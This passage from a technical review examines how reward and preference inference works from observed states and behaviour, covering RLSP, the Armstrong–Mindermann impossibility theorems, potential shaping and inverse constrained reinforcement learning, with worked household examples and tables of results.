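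The method also discards most of the available information about the initial state. Someone who sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport should infer one flight if she set out from New York and another if she set out from Tokyo, but the backward networks learn from many kinds of simulated behaviour and ignore the starting point. In exchange, the exact horizon matters much less. Lindner and colleagues point out that the algorithm could infer a past in which nothing ever happened and a person who wanted to do nothing. They did not see this in their experiments, but this explanation is always available if the observer knows nothing about the initial state.

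Deep RLSP still relies on a simulator for the forward runs. When dynamics learned from data replaced the simulator, the reward and behaviour worked inside the learned model but not in the actual environment. The backward networks produced reasonable-looking pasts for up to 10 steps, but errors compounded after that, and results were worse with a horizon of 30.

### A simple average does surprisingly well

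The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to control jointed bodies. Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward for a task and gave Deep RLSP only one state from that policy's behaviour. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it by the true reward.

For comparison they tried a much simpler method. It turns the observed state into features and rewards the learner for being in states with similar ones, without simulating any past. Given several states, it averages their features, so the researchers call it AverageFeatures. They also ran GAIL, an established method for imitating demonstrations, which received the action taken and the state that followed as well. These are the average scores over three runs with one observed state:

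| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1000 | 303 | 6 | 1000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 13236 | 4591 | 6466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13361 | 5730 | 12443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends if it falls | 3274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, falling costs points | 3363 | 1850 | 2537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP reached about a third of the trained policy's score on running forward, which is a lot to recover from one state. But AverageFeatures did as well or better on every task except the pendulum. It scored clearly higher on running backward, though the forward-running scores are too noisy to rank, with standard errors of 2073 and 3343.

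The likely reason is that a MuJoCo state records motion. Lindner and colleagues note that it includes the speeds of the joints as well as their positions. A learner given a single state from the middle of a cheetah's run can therefore copy the forward movement without inferring how the cheetah got there. So the running scores are little evidence that simulating the past helps.

The pendulum is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging failed there completely, but Deep RLSP's score of 303 has a standard error of 299. Three runs would give those figures if one scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. The researchers also had to add examples of an expert balancing the pendulum to the training data, because random behaviour never produced any.

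The stronger evidence comes from cases where the final state is misleading on its own. In the batteries world, the observed state contained one battery, so AverageFeatures inferred that nobody should use it up. Deep RLSP inferred that somebody had used the other battery on the train. Deep RLSP also learned from a single state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, while the policies from AverageFeatures looked nothing like balancing. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because an attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive.

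When the researchers trained policies harder on the rewards learned from the balancing and jumping examples, the cheetah's behaviour got worse. It fell over, did forward flips or jumped erratically. The rewards could guide some imitation but did not describe the skills well enough to be optimised.

Lindner and colleagues' experiments took the demonstrator's abilities as known. They say that the "human" and the "robot" were the same, so the learner could do exactly what the demonstrator could. A household robot has a different body from its owner's, so it would have to simulate what a person of the owner's age and health could have done, and they didn't test whether it can.

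### Pasts the model gets wrong

A dusty vase is the simplest of several ordinary cases that show what happens when one of the assumptions is false. If the observer's model leaves out that dust settles by itself, the model implies that somebody made the vase dusty, and the best explanation is that Alice likes dusty vases.

RLSP can get Alice's plan wrong even when its model of the physics is right, because it assumes her efforts end when the robot arrives. It therefore treats the state the robot finds as the result she was aiming at. A robot delivered the day before she moves house will find her living room full of boxes and may infer that she wants them there. To avoid this, it would have to consider that the boxes might be a step towards something else.

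In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) remove this assumption. They let the snapshot fall anywhere along a person's route and add up routes of every length instead of fixing a horizon. A snapshot is equally likely to come from any moment of a route, so a route of n steps that passes through the observed state gets a weight proportional to 1/n. In one of their puzzles, a figure standing beside a green key probably wants the blue gem, since the key opens the way to it. The key plays the same role as the moving boxes.

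They also greatly reduced the computation needed by tracing routes backwards from the observed position, using methods that computer graphics programmers developed to follow light from the camera back to a lamp. An earlier method needed over 300,000 simulated routes per goal on a seven-by-seven grid, and theirs gives comparable results with ten. When they asked 200 people to judge the same snapshots, the answers correlated strongly with the algorithm's. This shows that people reason in a similar way, but not that they are right, because they may well make the same assumptions as the algorithm about what the figure could do. The method also requires the layout and a list of possible goals.

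Chandra and colleagues describe RLSP as highly sensitive to the horizon, whereas Shah and colleagues say that its performance degrades gracefully. These claims are compatible because, with a bad horizon, the algorithm fails to infer the preference for apples, but the robot still does about as well as it would have with the written reward alone.

People want some things they have made no effort to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people want but didn't put there, and which has remained in spite of what they do. RLSP would therefore not infer that they want it. An observer might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since they clearly caused its share to rise. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

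Most places also have more than one occupant. Lindner and colleagues point out that each person acts under constraints the others impose, which a model of a single person leaves out. Suppose one flatmate wants the heating at 17 degrees, the other wants 21, and they settle on 19. A single-person model would infer a preference for 19, which neither flatmate has.

### How far learning the dynamics would go

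One can reply that assuming known dynamics was a temporary convenience for a first experiment. The dynamics are facts about the world and don't depend on anyone's values. A capable AI system will need to predict the world well for many other reasons, so it should end up knowing how dust settles and how vases break.

This is a good answer to the dust example. No system can learn dynamics from a single state, as both papers acknowledge, but it can learn them from other data or while it acts. Until it has learned them, errors in its model carry over into the reward it infers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how this happens when people compare pairs of recorded behaviours. A wrong model leads to wrong beliefs about what can't be seen, which distort the features of each recording and, in turn, the learned reward.

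The reply is weaker where the limits belong to a particular person. A system can learn anywhere how fast dust settles and apply that to every house. Bob's working hours, savings and bad back are empirical facts too, but the system has to learn them from him or from some record of him, and it may find neither in his room.

Accounting for what people know is harder still, because better knowledge of the world can make the inference worse, as timing Bob's cleaning did. Suppose Alice washes her wooden floor every week with a product that she believes protects the shine but that slowly dulls it. A system that knows no more than she does will infer that she wants a shiny floor. A system that knows what the product really does will assume she plans with that knowledge too, since RLSP uses the same dynamics for what she expects and for what happens. It will then conclude that she is trying to dull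 the floor. To get this right, the system needs a separate model of what Alice believes, which it can't get by learning more about the product.

People's knowledge changes, too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of an agent that is still learning, whose early actions may be poor guides to what it wants. In that paper, the observer sees the agent's whole sequence of states and actions. Someone who sees only the final state of a room can't tell which parts its owner arranged when they knew less.

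*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes that home-tidying robots should use interpretable constructs that reflect how people organise their things. A list of such features can come from research on people, so it is partly empirical. But a feature missing from the list can never get a weight, so whoever writes the list also decides which wants the system can find.

### Robots that skip the simulation

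Recent work on household robots often infers preferences from a room without simulating how it got that way. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements of household objects from 72 people, for instance in a pantry or a fridge. A program is given five earlier arrangements by one person and a half-filled sixth, and has to put the remaining objects where that person would. Their own program uses a language model to summarise where the person tends to put things, and allows for several acceptable places per object. Programs that used both the earlier arrangements and the current one did better than those that used only one of the two.

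Several arrangements by one person help show which features of an arrangement matter to them. If the peanut butter moves from shelf to shelf, its position today means little, but if it is always next to the bread, the grouping probably matters. The arrangements still don't show how limits affect people's choices, because the participants arranged the objects online, where a top shelf is as easy to reach as a low one and there is no time pressure. The data therefore reflect quite purely what people want. A robot that learns from them and then enters a real kitchen may assume that people prefer to keep jars on a low shelf when they simply can't reach higher.

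*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) relaxes the assumption that a room is already as its owner wants it. The robot first decides whether the existing objects are in the right places, and it can decline to place a new object that doesn't belong. It can therefore treat a vacuum cleaner in the middle of the floor as a mistake. But it doesn't model why the vacuum cleaner is there, so it can't distinguish an owner who forgot it from one who was too tired to put it away.

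Better evidence about the past could leave the observer with far fewer possible pasts to add up. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) combines ordinary pictures with heat and ultraviolet traces to reconstruct what somebody has just done in a scene. A camera like this might show which way Alice walked a few minutes ago, but it would not show whether she kept off the carpet to protect it or because her knee hurt.

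Software agents can often look for the limits. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 language models on 205 simulated tasks, mostly on a phone, in which the user leaves out something that the agent can discover by exploring. For example, a request to delete old documents doesn't cover files that have no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure is low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Newer models may do better. In 33 of the tasks, the missing fact concerns the user's own needs, such as poor eyesight. That limit is already recorded in information the agent can find, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from what the person left behind.

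## What the impossibility theorems rule out

A software agent may find a record of a person's limits on their phone, but most rooms contain no such record. A system might instead try to learn wants and limits together, by watching people until only one combination fits their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without assumptions about how people turn wants into actions.

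The impossibility theorems assume an observer far better informed than any visitor. This observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. It can already predict every action, so it would learn nothing from watching for longer.

### Every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward and a *planner*. The reward gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. A pair is *compatible* with a policy if its planner produces that policy from its reward.

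For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy when given that reward. This theorem has a one-line proof, because one possible planner produces the observed policy for every reward. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

Suppose that Alice always goes round a clean carpet and always crosses a marked one. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit this or any other policy:

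| Planner | Clean, go round | Clean, cross | Marked, go round | Marked, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what Alice does, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, Alice wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does. In the third, she always picks the action she hates most. With all three planners, she goes around the clean carpet and crosses the marked one.

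Banning these three wouldn't help much, because negating both halves of any explanation gives another that fits equally well. If the sensible explanation is that Alice is rational and wants a clean carpet, an Alice who wants a marked carpet and always chooses the worst way to get one would behave identically.

### How badly a helper could do

The *regret* of a helper's policy π under a reward R is how far it falls short of the best policy for someone with that reward:

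$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

Here V is the total reward the person can expect, and the star marks the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved for agents with corrupted reward signals:

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the worst regret possible. This follows from comparing any reward R with its negation, −R. A policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R, so the helper's regrets under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more.

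For example, suppose a helper must either clean Alice's carpet or leave it alone. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so a wrong choice has a regret of 2. A helper that always cleans has a regret of 2 if cleaning is wrong, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever choice is right. In the worst case, watching Alice gives the helper no advantage over tossing a coin.

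*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result for systems that learn from an archive of observations. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The result also applies to inferences from an untouched room, because the state of the room is such an archive.

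Both results concern the worst case. A helper that has some reason to think R is more likely than −R can do better on average, but that reason must come from something other than the behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would work here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation.

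Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy. One more line turns a program for what Alice does into a planner that does the same thing whatever the reward, or into a reward that gives 1 for doing it and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of anyone's behavior.

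Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of behaviour needs more information than a degenerate one, because it has to include where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each price was a mistake, whereas a degenerate one treats either everything or nothing these people did as a mistake. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that no short rule leads from behaviour to a sensible explanation.

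The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible explanations of somebody's behaviour are more complex than degenerate ones. The paper labels this a conjecture. It shows that sensible explanations are complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for somebody's behaviour might contain their wants and their way of planning as two of its parts. That sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain the same program as well. Nobody has found such a program or shown that none exists.

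The problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program's length. If a programming language expresses "pick the highest" as briefly as "pick the lowest", simplicity gives no reason to think Alice wants her carpet clean rather than marked.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right explanation and every rival explanation takes millions of characters. Changing languages alters lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can negate a function or search for its maximum. They admit that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. But a specially designed language doesn't avoid the theorem, because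 its designer would already have to know the right explanation.

Measuring a program's simplicity by its running time as well as its length changes little. Insisting on a simple reward or a simple planner alone doesn't help either, since the zero reward and the greedy planner are about as simple as possible. Requiring both halves to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

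### Limits can replace irrationality

Even a perfectly rational person acts like the indifferent planner, doing the same thing whatever she wants, if she has only one feasible policy. So the theorem has a version for limits, in which any reward is compatible with any policy if that policy was the only one the person could have followed.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't state this version, so it is an inference from their proof. They come closest in an appendix about manipulation, where they model someone forced into a policy by drugs, propaganda or brain surgery as having an indifferent planner in that situation. They are concerned with machines that override people's preferences, but the same reasoning applies to someone who is tied up or working a double shift.

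The limits can leave a person several options, as long as they remove every option she would have liked better than the one she took. A student who wants a spotless room may have only two minutes before her bus leaves. She can still choose between pushing her clothes under the bed and leaving them on the floor, but neither choice would show that she wants the room spotless.

False beliefs can have the same effect as the planner that always picks the worst action. If Alice wants the carpet marked but thinks that walking around it marks it and crossing it keeps it clean, she will walk around it as reliably as someone who wants it clean.

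Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. A player holds a full house, and her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. She is rational in both cases, but the two rewards are exact opposites, and the only other difference is what she believes about his hand.

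*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for choices between pairs of options. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are the difference in reward, multiplied by how much attention the person pays, plus a lean towards the default option. If people choose option A over option B 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2. With an attention multiplier of 1, the reward could be 2 higher for A than for B, with no lean, or 1 lower for A, with a lean of 3 towards it. Both explanations fit the choices equally well, and larger models or more comparisons can't separate them without restrictions on attention or defaults.

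*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only a person's actions can't identify certain fixed biases. It leaves open whether passive observation can identify biases that depend on what the person already believes. It also proves that people with one such bias, who reinterpret bad outcomes as good ones, can get permanently stuck on an inferior option. An observer could easily mistake their repeated choice for a preference.

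### What stays ambiguous when the planner and limits are known

Suppose the observer knows all of Alice's limits and that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. This removes most of the ambiguity, but several rewards still produce the same policy.

Write γ for the *discount factor*, which is how much a reward on the next trip counts compared with the same reward now. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. It adds the potential of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted potential that the person can expect in the next state:

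$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

The potentials of later states cancel out, so shaping raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). Choice probabilities depend only on differences between these values, so the policy doesn't change.

As Kang recounts, Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that shaping is also the only ambiguity left when the dynamics and the discount factor are known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a corresponding result for the models AI researchers use, and explain it by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers and the policy provides n(k − 1), which leaves one free number for each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend such results to continuous states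 and actions.

For example, suppose Alice plans ahead with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, and set the potential to 0 for a clean carpet and 4 for a marked one. Crossing a clean carpet marks it, so the reward for crossing changes from 0 to 0 + 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2. A marked carpet stays marked, so the reward for each trip over or round it changes from 0 to 0 + 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.

| Trip | Original reward | Shaped reward |
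|---|---|---|
| Clean carpet, go round | 2 | 2 |
| Clean carpet, cross | 0 | −2 |
| Marked carpet, either route | 0 | 2 |

With either reward, Alice goes around a clean carpet with probability 0.97 and chooses at random once it is marked. That first probability was 0.88 when she considered each trip on its own. She likes a clean carpet under the original reward, whereas under the shaped one she is just as happy with a marked carpet but hates making the first mark herself.

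This matters to a helper that could have a marked carpet cleaned overnight. With the original reward, the cleaning would raise what Alice gets on her next trip from 0 to 2 if she went round. With the shaped reward, she already gets 2 per trip and gains nothing from the cleaning.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance. Kang calls this a normalisation, because the model can still represent any preferences over actions. It does not harm predictions about the same hallway. But if an analyst fixed the reward for crossing at 0 in both states, only the original reward would fit, and the analyst would have decided without evidence whether to call the cleaner.

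Another approach is to assume, as RLSP does, that people care about states and not actions. In the hallway, this leaves only one reward, up to an added constant. It is 4 for a trip that starts on a clean carpet and 0 for one that starts on a marked carpet. But this result depends on assuming that nobody minds making marks. Kang also examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method for learning which part of a score is reward and which is potential. It succeeds only if the reward depends on states alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and the training reaches an exact optimum.

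Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics, or two different discount factors, can identify the reward up to a constant. This is one reason to compare people in different circumstances.

The ambiguity is more serious for people who don't discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. In its example, a person with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (+30). Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

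A visitor who finds an unused gym card can't tell from it whether its owner wants to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that even someone who sees a person's full policy, and knows how that person turns rewards into behaviour, generally can't learn enough about the reward to work out which policy would be best for that person.

### Why a single state is worse

A visitor who sees only the final state faces all the ambiguity that remains for someone who knows the whole policy, and in the hallway example the visitor faces more. Alice's policy consists of two numbers, the probability that she goes round a clean carpet and the probability that she goes round a marked one. The reward has four numbers, so knowing the full policy leaves two of them free. Whether the carpet is clean after ten trips depends only on the first probability, so even knowing the exact probability of a clean carpet would leave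 three free. The visitor doesn't know even that probability, because they see only one outcome.

A room can also contain direct evidence of its occupant's limits, such as a walking stick by the door or a shift rota on the fridge. This doesn't contradict the comparison, because the observers in the theorems already know everything about the environment. But a real visitor may learn more from such evidence than from the state of the carpet.

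### Which assumptions are enough

The planner-reward theorem is so strong because it allows any planner, including one that ignores what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody can calculate the probability of a policy given a reward without first assigning a probability to each planner. They compare this to Hume's argument that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

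Once the observer supplies those probabilities, ordinary inference works again. Suppose the observer initially thinks Alice is as likely to want a marked carpet as a clean one. Whatever she wants, the observer gives her a 90% chance of acting sensibly, a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what would suit her, and a 9% chance of following a habit that is equally likely to take her across the carpet or around it. If she goes around a clean carpet, the probability that she wants it clean is 0.90 + 0.045, or 0.945, which gives odds of about 17 to 1. If the observer had thought her equally likely to act sensibly or perversely, the odds would have stayed even.

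A fairly mild assumption, that people serve their own wants much more often than they defeat them, is enough to tell whether Alice wants something or its opposite. But her behaviour can't confirm that assumption, because an Alice who had the opposite wants and acted against them would have done the same things. Such assumptions concern what counts as a want or as an error, and observation alone can't establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative*.

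Ordinary limits are easier to deal with in one respect, because people can check many of them. Bob's room was clean with probability 0.119, which in the cost version means that w = c − 2. If his visitor could establish that c, the cost of cleaning, is between 3 and 4, w would be between 1 and 2, which would mean that Bob likes a clean room even though his is usually messy.

However, a stopwatch measures hours, and the visitor needs a further assumption to put those hours on the same scale as Bob's wants. Whether exhaustion prevents Bob from cleaning or he prefers rest to a tidy room is also partly a normative question.

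Researchers disagree about how hard such assumptions are to supply. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. They argue that people often agree when they judge what others want and where others are being irrational, so people must already share some normative assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also give evidence that these judgements are complicated and vary between cultures, which suggests that a small set may be hard to find.

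The blog post *humans have no values* describes a machine that presses one button at first, and a different one after an outsider presses a button marked X. Several rewards fit this behavior naturally, and the post concludes that agents have values only relative to strong assumptions about their rationality. Another post, *Normative assumptions*, considers rules such as trusting people when they express regret, or trusting their answers in general, but notes that people lie and have biased views of themselves. So whether people's statements can get around the theorem depends on when those statements are reliable.

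*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) offers a more practical way to supply the missing assumption. Its method learns from cases in which the rewards are already known how people turn rewards into behaviour, then applies this to new cases. This replaces a guess about the planner with the assumption that people behave similarly in both sets of cases. That assumption could fail if, for instance, someone tidies carefully when a researcher asks them to but much less carefully at home.

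*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) is more optimistic and starts from the reward instead of the planner. It argues that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. For example, if Bob values his health and knows that dust makes his asthma worse, he probably values a clean room even if he never has time to clean it. This could help with wants that leave no trace. But the system must first get some of Bob's values right, and the opposite values might be just as well connected.

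Strong assumptions are also risky. *Supervised Reward Inference* warns that inference can go badly wrong when the assumed model of behaviour is slightly off, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn of disastrous decisions made with high confidence. For example, the visitor who assumed that Bob always had time to clean got a precise answer with the wrong sign.

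## Inferring the constraints from behaviour

The visitor who assumed that Bob always had time had fixed Bob's limits and searched for his wants. One can also fix the wants and search for the limits. AI researchers call this *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. It starts from a record of what people did and a reward they are supposed to have pursued, and looks for constraints that would explain why they didn't do better. (Economists meet a related problem when they can't observe someone's choice set.)

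Much of this work builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which uses the word "constraint" broadly. In one of its examples, a general model of driving allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid more than 100 km/h, and a particular engine may not manage more than 4 m/s². An observer sees only that the car never exceeds either limit, so an inferred constraint may be a rule or a missing capability.

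### Three routes across a courtyard

Suppose Carol walks from a gate to her office door every morning. She can cross the lawn in 1 minute, take the path around it in 2, or go around the building in 5. An analyst assumes that she only wants to save time, with a reward of −1 per minute, and that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. On all ten recorded mornings, she took the path.

Write ξ for a route, R(ξ) for its reward and C for a set of constraints. If none of Carol's N trips breaks C, the probability of the record is

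$$P(\text{record} \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

A trip that breaks C has probability 0. The analyst takes the reward as known, so adding a constraint changes only Z. The best constraint is therefore the one that an unconstrained person would be most likely to break, among those that Carol did not break.

| Forbidden | Chance of the path on one trip | Chance of ten trips by the path | Gap |
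|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.265 | 1.7 in a million | 1.327 |
| Outside route | 0.269 | 2.0 in a million | 1.313 |
| Lawn | 0.953 | 0.62 | 0.049 |
| Lawn and outside route | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the predicted mix of routes is from the recorded one. Here it equals the negative logarithm of the path's probability.

An unconstrained Carol would cross the lawn on 72% of mornings, so the algorithm forbids the lawn first, which reduces the gap by 1.278. Forbidding the outside route as well would make the fit perfect. Forbidding everything that nobody did always gives the best fit, so a search for the best fit alone would always forbid all of it. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next would reduce the gap by no more than a threshold, usually 0.1. Forbidding the outside route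 would reduce the gap by only 0.049, so the algorithm stops after the lawn.

Adding constraints one by one may not find the best set, but comparing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. Scobee and Sastry prove that, after any number of steps, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

The gap depends on the mix of routes, not on the number of trips recorded. After one trip by the path, the algorithm would forbid the lawn just as it does after ten, even though an unconstrained Carol takes the path about one morning in four. A small record can therefore easily produce a false constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, false constraints became rarer as the number of recorded trips grew.

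### Barriers nobody wanted to cross

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid, where simulated agents went from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by short routes. From 100 trips, the algorithm found forbidden squares, a forbidden type of terrain and a forbidden kind of move. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom right would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed.

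The same would happen to Carol if someone fenced off the outside route. This would matter if she started parking her car behind the building, because the fence would be in her way every morning even though the algorithm had reported that the route was open.

In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, which the algorithm treated as a grid of one-foot squares. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three that the obstacle didn't cover. A lower threshold might have caught the missing squares but could also have added more false ones.

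This test is more convincing than the simulation in one respect. Scobee and Sastry learned the "known reward" from people walking through the same space without the obstacle, rather than guessing it. But this requires a record from a time or place without the obstacle, which a visitor to a stranger's house doesn't have.

### When the known reward is wrong

Suppose now that the lawn is open, and that Carol dislikes muddy shoes as much as four extra minutes of walking. She would take the path on 91% of mornings, and the probability of her taking it ten mornings in a row would be 0.39. The analyst's reward has no term for mud, so the algorithm infers that the lawn is forbidden, exactly as before. If her employer read this result and put up a sign inviting people to cross, she would still keep to the path because of the mud, so stepping stones would help her more.

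The algorithm can also go wrong when the reward includes the right want but gives it the wrong strength. If the analyst assumes a penalty of only 0.5 for each minute Carol spends, forbidding the lawn leaves a gap of 0.20, because someone so patient would occasionally go around the outside. This gap exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm forbids the outside route too.

Keeping the set of constraints small is a reasonable way to avoid inventing barriers, but there may be many real ones. The method also needs a record without any violations. If Carol ran across the lawn once because she was late, the record would have probability 0 under "the lawn is forbidden", and the algorithm could no longer infer a rule she normally obeys.

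Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different pairs of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Researchers therefore generally make the strong assumption that the reward is known, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the observed behaviour. Their methods are hard to test on real people because, for instance, nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. The benchmark instead uses artificial experts trained under constraints that the researchers chose. It measures how well a method finds constraints when the given reward is right, but not whether anyone could get the reward right for a person.

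### Why a ban looks like a large penalty

If the analyst no longer knows what Carol wants, her behaviour could mean either that she may not cross the lawn or that she hates crossing it. The analyst can model the dislike as a penalty M on top of the minute the crossing takes. With M = 10, she would cross on about one morning in 8,500, and as M grows the probability falls towards 0, which is the probability under a ban. A record of ordinary length would not be enough to distinguish the two. One program in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues enforces constraints by subtracting an unlimited amount from the reward for anything forbidden.

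A ban and a penalty that explain the same choice can still lead to different choices when something else changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a traveller who always takes a route worth 9 although a shorter one is worth 10. A ban on the shorter route explains this, and so does a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers its value to 8.5. If the value of the longer route then fell to 8, a traveller facing the penalty would switch to the shorter route, but one facing the ban would not. The survey gives this as a reason to learn constraints separately from rewards, since a ban carries over to new settings unchanged, though this helps only if there really was a ban.

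### A cap that hides how much someone wants something

The lawn was either open or closed, but many constraints only limit how often someone can do something. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how such limits affect inferences about the reward. Unlike Scobee and Sastry, they assume the observer knows the constraints and infers only what the person wants.

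Their simplest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2, and a rule that caps the second action at three quarters of the time. Suppose Dan exercises every day, lifting weights is worth 0 to him and swimming is worth 2, and his gym lets him swim on at most 75% of days. He would swim on 88% of days without the cap, so with it he swims on exactly 75%.

An observer who doesn't know about the cap will infer that swimming is worth ln 3, or 1.10, more to Dan than weights, since a difference of that size makes someone swim 75% of the time. One who knows about it can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10. It could be 2 or 200, because beyond that point raising the reward for swimming can't make Dan swim any more often. A penalty doesn't have to be large to imitate a constraint. Here, a penalty of 0.90 on swimming would have the same effect on Dan's behaviour as the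 cap, because it would take the difference from 2 down to 1.10.

In general, a constraint *binds* when a person goes right up to it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that each binding constraint adds a further ambiguity to the potential shaping that was there already. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the rewards that explain a policy π are

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \text{shaping} + \sum_{i\ \text{binding}} \xi_i\, c_i(s,a), \qquad \xi_i \ge 0$$

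where cᵢ is whatever constraint i limits. For Dan, c is 1 for swimming and 0 for weights. His true reward has ξ = 0.90, but every other ξ from 0 upwards fits his behaviour as well.

The observer still learns more from a cap than from a ban. Because Dan swims as often as the cap allows, the observer knows that he likes swimming at least 1.10 more than weights. If the gym had no pool, swimming would drop out of his choice formula, and the observer couldn't tell whether he loved it or hated it.

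Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also measured what it costs to ignore constraints. In a grid of 36 squares, an agent earned 0.5 in each of two squares and could spend no more than 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. From the agent's exact behaviour, they inferred a reward for each square and gave it to a new agent:

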